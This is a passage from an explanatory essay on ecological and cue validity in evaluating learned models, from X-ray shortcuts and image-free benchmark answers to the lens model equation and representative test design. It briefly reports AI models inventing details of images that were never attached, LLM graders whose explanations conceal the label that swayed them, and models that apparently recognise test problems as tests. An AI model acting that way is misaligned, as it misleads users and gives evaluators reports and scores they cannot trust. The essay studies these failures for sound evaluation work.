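This does not settle the matter in favour of texture. Jiang and colleagues both matched the damage and replaced tile shuffling with warping, so the warping may account for part of the change. Blurring also weakens shape, and in their checks blurred images kept only 57% of the original score on one measure of shape. The hand-designed features may miss information that the networks use.

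Part of the dispute is about words, since one team may use "texture" for what another calls "local shape". Geirhos and colleagues, for example, counted a picture filled with many bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. The evidence is fairly consistent that older convolutional networks relied more than people do on small-scale structure, and that changing the training can greatly reduce this reliance. Whether to call that structure texture or local shape depends on the definition and on the operation that removes it.

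### Cue validity in photographs, medical images and aerial images

If models adapt to their environments, the cues they use should differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields. Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most on everyday photographs, while removing colour generally had the largest effect on medical images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images were more sensitive to texture smoothing than networks trained on the other two fields.

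It seems plausible that these differences reflect cue validity. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline, and pathologists stain tissue so that its colour is informative. Results for individual ImageNet categories are consistent with this. Networks relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the categories, but their reliance on local shape was unusually low for some, including corn, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras, whose stripes remain visible when the image is shuffled.

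But Burgert and colleagues did not measure validity separately from the networks' behaviour. A direct test would be to train new networks on images that contain only one cue and measure how well they predict the labels in each field. The small-patch version of ResNet-50 comes close to this for ImageNet, but the study has no equivalent for the other two fields. The medical average also combines very different results. One of the five collections consists of greyscale chest X-rays, so removing colour has no effect on it. Smoothing the texture mattered for images of blood cells but hardly at all for images of the retina.

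A cue can also be valid only within one dataset, as colour would be if it depended on one laboratory's stain.

### X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports such a cue in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

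Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image in a combined pool, without looking for any sign of disease, gives an AUC of 0.861, where 1 is perfect. Networks could identify the hospital system in more than 99.9% of images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To test whether the difference in disease rates mattered, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that the rates were either equal or differed tenfold. The tenfold difference improved performance at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. With equal rates, performance at Indiana was about the same as at the training hospitals.

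This experiment separates the dataset's contribution from the network's. The dataset made the hospital a valid cue, and the drop in Indiana shows that using that cue hurt the network's performance there. Often only the dataset's contribution is known. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published work on detecting COVID-19 from X-rays took its comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network could separate the groups by body size alone. This is a serious defect in the data, but it does not show that any particular network used body size.

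### X-ray questions answered without the X-ray

Newer systems combine images and text, so the question itself can contain cues to the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, the model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

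This result shows that the benchmark is flawed, because something in the wording or structure of its questions predicts the answers. Asadi and colleagues do not identify what. The result can't show whether the multimodal models ignored the X-rays, because the winning model was a different one that had trained on this benchmark's questions.

The team also gave four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six other benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions with the images and 45% without them. It keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 25%, so it keeps only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%.

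The same study did find a failure in the models themselves. When asked about images that nobody had attached, the leading models it tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, read out a Texas number plate. However, a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is there, and testing whether it does requires changing the image.

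Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes/no questions. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite. A perfect reader would keep all its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and change them all when it flipped. The table shows what happened to answers that were originally correct.

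| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers kept when the correct answer stayed the same | Answers changed when the correct answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

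LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its answers did not depend on whether the disease was present. The top three models did use the X-ray, but when a new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they kept about half of the answers that had been correct before.

Accuracy alone could not have revealed this. The right answer to every question in one set of 452 was "yes", and the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than any multimodal model that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored 50–73%. The audit covered only systems with openly available weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

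Benchmarks made only of text can have the same defect. CLadder is a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on superficial features of these questions, and it reached 87% accuracy. A model can answer many questions about whether an action makes an outcome more likely just by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

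Five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy when the questions left out how the variables affect one another, which a formal solution needs. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. That is plausible, since fine-tuning on 2,000 such questions raised the accuracy of four smaller models from 52–64% to over 80%, but the researchers could not inspect the commercial models' training data. Comparing the two probabilities is also the correct method when nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, so a model that assumed this simplest case would often be right too.

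### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance is a reason to walk, but the car has to be there. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, and in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

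Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated why. They asked seven openly available models about car washes at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. For each distance *d*, they measured the model's preference for walking:

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

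If a model treated the car as a strict requirement, *s* would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta,\qquad \delta<0$$

The car therefore affected the models' answers, but only as one factor weighed against the distance, and in six of the seven models the short distance outweighed it. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its *s* was 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as probable as driving. The car wash shifted *s* by about −2.5, to −1.6, which makes driving about five times as probable as walking.

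A correct answer to one such question is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected the requirement, because a model that always recommended driving would also be right. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the best choice. For example, someone has to move a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. Human raters checked the right answers before any model received the questions. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the option that meets the requirement, such as driving.

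| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted as if one applied when it didn't. All ten models made this error more often than they missed a requirement. The human score is somewhat inflated because the team kept only scenarios that most raters agreed on.

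The original failure persisted among the study's commercial models, which date from July 2026. In scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, the ten models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Two of the ten made almost no errors of this kind. More recent models may do better, partly because the viral question may now be in their training data.

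Asking the models to think step by step, or to list the necessary conditions first, hardly helped. Only one of 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. An automated grader whose instructions mentioned the requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions without the requirement. A researcher who relied on that grader would have mistaken its errors for the models' errors.

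### Why published failures do not give a base rate

These cases don't show that models rely on shortcuts most of the time, because researchers look for failures where they expect to find them. In a broader set of questions by Li and colleagues, 14 models averaged 84.2% when a hidden requirement applied. They averaged 61.5% on the hardest group, which covers requirements like the one in the famous car-wash question. The team wrote these questions to contain a misleading cue, so even the 84.2% doesn't measure how well models do on ordinary questions.

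How often a model fails in use also depends on how often users ask questions with hidden requirements. A model that missed such requirements 40% of the time would make this error in 0.4% of its answers if 1% of questions had one, and in 4% if 10% did. The study measures how often models miss these requirements, but not how common the requirements are.

The X-ray studies have a similar limitation. Successes at new hospitals attract less attention than failures, but both occur. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained at a single hospital system did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from their own system, although they did worse at each other's hospitals. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* reports an AUC of 0.841 for detecting chest diseases on X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data.

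The published record can also make failures look too rare. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test medical systems only on patients from the same source as the training data. Those tests miss any shortcut that works on patients from that source. To estimate how often models fail, researchers would have to choose models and cases without regard to whether they were likely to fail.

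## Using ecological validity to evaluate learned models

The two meanings of ecological validity lead to two ways of evaluating a trained model. Brunswik meant cue validity, so an evaluator using his meaning checks whether the model relies on the cues that predict the outcome where people will use it. This can explain why a model fails. The later meaning is realism, so an evaluator using it checks whether the test cases resemble the ones the model will face. If they do, the evaluator can use the test results to estimate how often the model will fail.

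### Comparing cue use with cue validity

The first approach takes four steps:

1. Name the cues that could predict the outcome, including any that the designers hope the model will ignore.
2. Collect cases from the environment of use, with their true outcomes, and estimate how well each cue predicts the outcome there.
3. Change one cue at a time in those cases and measure how often the model's answer changes.
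4. Compare the results. If the model depends heavily on a cue with little validity, that cue is a likely source of errors.

The second step usually takes the most work because it needs many cases with known outcomes. With 100 cases, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, so a validity of 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. With 2,500 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

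The recorded outcome also has to be the one that matters. A cue that predicts the cost of patients' care well, for example, may predict their need for care badly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems looked promising but disappointed in use. One system used cost as a measure of need, and too few Black patients were enrolled as a result.

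In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) carried out the third step on 13 language models. In their scenarios, two sources disagree and one has a better record of accuracy. They swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how much more often the model sided with the source that now had the better record. In a separate request, they asked the model which record was better. The table shows five of the models.

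| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the exchange (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All five models could identify the cue almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how much they used it. The experiment can't show which models used it appropriately, because the scenarios are artificial and a record's validity in real disputes is unknown. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to the prompt raised the cue's effect by 39 and 47 points in two other Qwen models. Evaluators should therefore measure cue use with the prompt the deployed system will use.

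Asking a model to explain its answer can't replace the third step. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models that graded other models' answers favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

The fourth step needs care when cues overlap. If two cues nearly always agree, a model loses little accuracy by using only one of them, even though both are valid. A fairer standard is the weight each cue gets in a rule fitted to all the cues together.

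### The lens model equation

The lens model equation sums up this comparison in a few numbers. Hammond introduced it to the study of judgment, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in a review of his work. It requires two linear regressions on the same cases and the same cues. One predicts the true outcome, and the other predicts the judge's answers. Then

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

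- *r* is achievement, the correlation between the answers and the true outcomes.
- *R<sub>e</sub>* is the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions. It measures how predictable the environment is from these cues.
- *R<sub>s</sub>* is the correlation between the answers and the second regression's predictions. It measures how consistently the judge applies one fixed weighting of the cues.
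- *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It measures how well the judge's weighting matches the environment's.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the terms with a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of cancer from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgments correlated at −0.001 with how long the patients lived. This correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the slides contained little information about survival (low *R<sub>e</sub>*), the pathologists judged similar slides differently (low *R<sub>s</sub>*), or they gave the wrong features the most weight (low *G*).

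The equation can also show how an unchanged model performs in a new environment. Suppose there are two uncorrelated cues, the model uses only the first, and *C* is zero. The numbers are invented.

| | Training environment | Environment of use |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the first cue | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Validity of the second cue | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| *R<sub>e</sub>* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *R<sub>s</sub>* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
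| *G* | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Achievement (*G* × *R<sub>e</sub>* × *R<sub>s</sub>*) | 0.684 | 0.144 |

The outcome is as predictable and the model as consistent as before, but the model's achievement falls by nearly four-fifths. If the task is a yes/no question with equal numbers of each answer, these correlations correspond to 84% and 57% correct answers.

Achievement would fall just as far if *G* stayed at 0.95 and *R<sub>e</sub>* dropped to 0.17, but the remedy would be different. Retraining on cases from the new environment can recover most of the loss when *G* has fallen. If *R<sub>e</sub>* has fallen, no linear rule based on these cues can do well, so the designers need better cues.

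*G* also measures how well a simple rule fits its environment. Suppose the correct weights for three uncorrelated cues are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Tallying, which weights the cues equally, has a *G* of 0.98, and a rule that uses only the best cue has a *G* of 0.71. If the correct weights are instead 0.7, 0.1 and 0.05, tallying has a *G* of 0.69 and the one-cue rule has a *G* of 0.99. Tallying therefore suits the first environment and the one-cue rule suits the second, as the theory of ecological rationality would predict.

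### Applications to language models

Researchers have begun to apply this method, in part, to neural networks. The clearest case is *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which used the equation on language models deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study compared six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant.

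One set of texts was 300 short chat messages. The regressions used 34 properties, such as word frequency and readability, and *R<sub>e</sub>* was 0.56. For four of the post-trained models, *G* was between −0.49 and −0.61 on held-out messages. A negative *G* means the model tends to weight cues in the wrong direction, so applying its weights more consistently would make it less accurate.

Several of these models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing. But the AI messages came from models instructed to write like friends in a group chat, and they contained more verbs and adverbs than the human ones. A fifth model had a *G* of +0.37, so not every model made this error.

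Laubrock estimated the models' use of cues by regression, but notes that this shows which properties correlate with the answers, not which ones cause them. If long words and nouns tend to occur together, a model that responds only to nouns will also appear to respond to long words. Changing each cue directly would show which one the model responds to.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) made a related comparison using 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They described each case with 45 yes/no cues and fitted one regression to the court's decisions and one to each model's. They then compared the court's weights with each model's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are proportional and −1 when they are opposite. Across ten models, the similarity ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 and did not track the models' price or general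 benchmark scores.

Models with weights closer to the court's also predicted its decisions more accurately. When the team described the court's weighting in the prompt, the similarity between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. Because the environment here is a set of human decisions, a good match shows that a model agrees with the court but doesn't show that the court was right.

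None of these studies both measures cue validity in a real environment of use and intervenes on the model. Laubrock measured validity but not the effect of changing cues, while Zhang and colleagues did the reverse. The full four-step procedure is therefore still a proposal.

### What the equation can miss

The regressions are linear, which may be a bigger problem for networks than for people. Suppose there are two independent cues, each present half the time, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. If a network has learned this rule perfectly, a linear regression still shows no relation between either cue and the answer, so *R<sub>e</sub>* and *R<sub>s</sub>* are both zero. The network looks completely inconsistent, and its perfect achievement comes entirely from *C*. In studies of people, *C* averages only about 0.08, so Kaufmann and colleagues leave it out of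 their analysis. Nobody has shown that it is also small for neural networks.

One solution is to replace the regressions with more flexible models. Yoon, He and Bolton, in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*, used neural networks to model human judges in a study of air traffic control. However, a flexible model's weights are harder to interpret.

*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* notes that the equation also leaves out the weights of individual cues. A low *G* shows that something is wrong with the weighting but not which cue is responsible, so evaluators still need the cue-by-cue comparison. Correlations also ignore scale, so doubling every risk estimate leaves a model's *r* unchanged, but a hospital that acted on the doubled estimates would treat far too many people. *From direct scoring to cue integration* recommends reporting errors in the original units alongside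 correlations.

### Representative design

Brunswik's representative design is the relevant idea for tests. It requires researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a study from the 1940s, Brunswik had a student interrupted at irregular moments of her daily life and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. She saw the objects at their normal distances and in their normal surroundings, so the cues kept their usual relations to size and to one another.

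The equivalent for a language model would be a random sample of the requests people actually send, with the attached documents and the earlier conversation. A set of questions that looks realistic may still fail this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

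A result's certainty also depends on how many situations were sampled. A thousand questions about ten documents provide only ten independent samples of the documents a user might have. Laubrock warns of this problem in the study of German texts. The newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow.

### How closely benchmarks resemble use

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how closely each benchmark's tasks resembled real ones. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published percentages. A benchmark can appear in more than one row.

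| Kind of task | Share | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task, such as writing a working database query | under 10% | fewer than 45 |
| Partly real, such as real shopping requests on a mock website | 32.3% | about 144 |
| Representative, such as exam-style science questions | 36.9% | about 164 |
| Constructed, such as questions about fictional conversations | 40.7% | about 181 |

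About 127 benchmarks used only constructed tasks. The third row's label is looser than Brunswik's standard, since exam questions can resemble scientific work without being a sample of it. About 76 benchmarks used random sampling, and about 31 of them used no other method. Even then, the sample often came from an existing collection of texts. About 139 benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting.

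These figures describe academic practice, and the review may miss tests that companies developed but didn't publish at conferences. Classifying the benchmarks also took judgment. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but complete real-world tasks were clearly rare.

### A test built with journalists

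Some researchers have instead tried to design benchmarks around people's work. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a one-day workshop with 23 people who work in or with newsrooms. Beforehand, the researchers surveyed the participants on how important it was to test various tasks and values. Using the answers and earlier research, the team chose six uses of AI, including summarising, fact checking and extracting information from documents, and six values, such as accuracy, transparency and timeliness.

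Small groups then discussed how they used AI for each task and how they would judge its performance. For each value, they considered how a system might violate it and how to test for that. The team used the results to design a "cookbook" for newsroom evaluations, with a prototype for extracting information. Journalists can adapt it to their own material instead of relying on a single score.

This makes the content of a test more relevant, but it is not yet representative design. The participants were chosen for their experience with AI, and the survey asked what was important to test, not what newsrooms do most often. To estimate its own error rate, a newsroom would still have to draw a random sample from its work and have someone check the answers.

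Even a test made of real work is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use if the model can recognise it as a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of the programming problems in one benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

### Environments that change

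A representative sample describes the environment at the time of sampling. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, which could explain the negative values of *G*. Earlier assistants wrote formally, so long words may once have been a valid cue. If so, the cue lost its validity because developers changed the systems that produce the text.

Deploying a model can change its environment. If schools used an AI-text detector that relied on formal language, students would soon ask their assistants for plainer text. A system that works well can also make a valid cue look weak. Suppose a hospital's alarm responds to early signs of an illness, and doctors then treat the patients in time to prevent it. In the hospital's new records, those signs will seem to predict the illness less well than before, although the disease has not changed. An evaluator who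 updated the signs' validity from those records would wrongly conclude that the alarm should stop using them.

Evaluators can partly deal with such changes by dating and repeating their estimates, and by recording what people did in response to the model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that developers publish a model's answer to every test question as well as the total score. Others could then find questions that are out of date or that every new model answers correctly. This would help maintain a test, but it can't show whether the remaining questions still resemble current use.

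### Choosing the reference environment

Evaluators also have to choose which environment to judge a model against. Many general-purpose models are used in more than one environment, and the choice can determine which model looks better. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks, observes that researchers hope a benchmark represents a wider class of problems but rarely check this explicitly.

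Suppose one detector of AI text is right about 90% of news articles and 40% of chat messages, while another is right about 75% of both. The first is more accurate overall only if more than 70% of the texts are news articles. Laubrock found a similar difference between types of text after adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages tended to be wrong.

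This is a serious objection to any unqualified claim that a model is ecologically valid, but much less so to a claim about a specific use, such as sorting one hospital's X-rays during a given year. Hammond, like Holleman and colleagues, asked for such specific claims when criticising vague appeals to the "real world". Developers of general-purpose models could report results for several named environments and let each user weight them.

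### Valid cues that a model should not use

A model can match its environment closely and still be unacceptable. Weller and Barkett also studied a German dataset of past credit ratings, fitting a regression to the ratings and calculating each attribute's relative weight. The attribute that combines sex and marital status had a weight of 0.16, and foreign-worker status had 0.13. These protected attributes counted about as much as ordinary financial ones such as housing and property, which each had 0.16.

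The five language models in this test gave the two protected attributes less weight than the lender had. This difference lowers their match with the lender under the lens model, but it may be an improvement under anti-discrimination law. Weller and Barkett conclude that the same measurements can help bring a model closer to an organisation's policy or audit that policy, depending on whether the policy deserves to be copied.

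Removing the protected attribute from the data does not solve the problem, because other cues can stand in for it. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode carries much of the same information as race. A test that changed only an applicant's stated race might find no effect, even if the model still treated the groups differently because of where they live. Evaluators therefore also need to change likely substitutes and compare error rates between groups.

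Which cues a model may use is a legal and moral question that can't be answered by measuring cue validity. Once people have decided which cues to forbid, evaluators can check whether the model's use of a forbidden cue is close to zero, and they can use the lens model equation to calculate how much the restriction lowers achievement.

### Combining representative and unrepresentative tests

Representative samples contain few examples of rare situations, including the ones where a failure would do the most harm. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Evaluators would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

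Averages can hide failures on rare cases even when the sample includes them. According to Mondal and Bhardwaj, a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal validation but missed 67% of cases in practice and raised many false alarms. If 2% of patients had sepsis, a hypothetical system that missed 67% of cases but raised no false alarms would still be right about 98.7% of the time.

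The solution is to test rare cases on purpose and then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs. If kind *k* makes up a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of real use and the model fails on a share *e<sub>k</sub>* of such cases, the overall failure rate is

$$E=\sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

If one kind of case makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. An evaluator could instead test 800 ordinary cases and 200 of the rare kind, and might find failure rates of 2% and 30%. Weighted by how often each kind occurs in use, the overall failure rate is 2.03%, barely higher than for ordinary cases alone. But if each rare failure does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the rare cases account for about 94% of the expected harm. The evaluator can use a representative sample to estimate how common each kind of case is, and the test with extra rare cases to get a usable estimate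 of their failure rate.

Unrepresentative tests, such as balanced bird images, photographs with one cue suppressed and the inductive bias probe, can also show which rule a model has learned. Evaluators can use them to find which cues the model relies on, then measure the validity of those cues in a representative sample. Brunswik's objection to balanced designs largely does not apply when they are used this way.

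Bean and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for language models, with random or stratified sampling of tasks and extra questions aimed at known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to rewording. The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on how well the constructed cases represent real ones. A 30% failure rate on the test will overstate the danger if evaluators make the rare cases more confusing than real ones of the same kind, and understate it if they think of only the most obvious examples.
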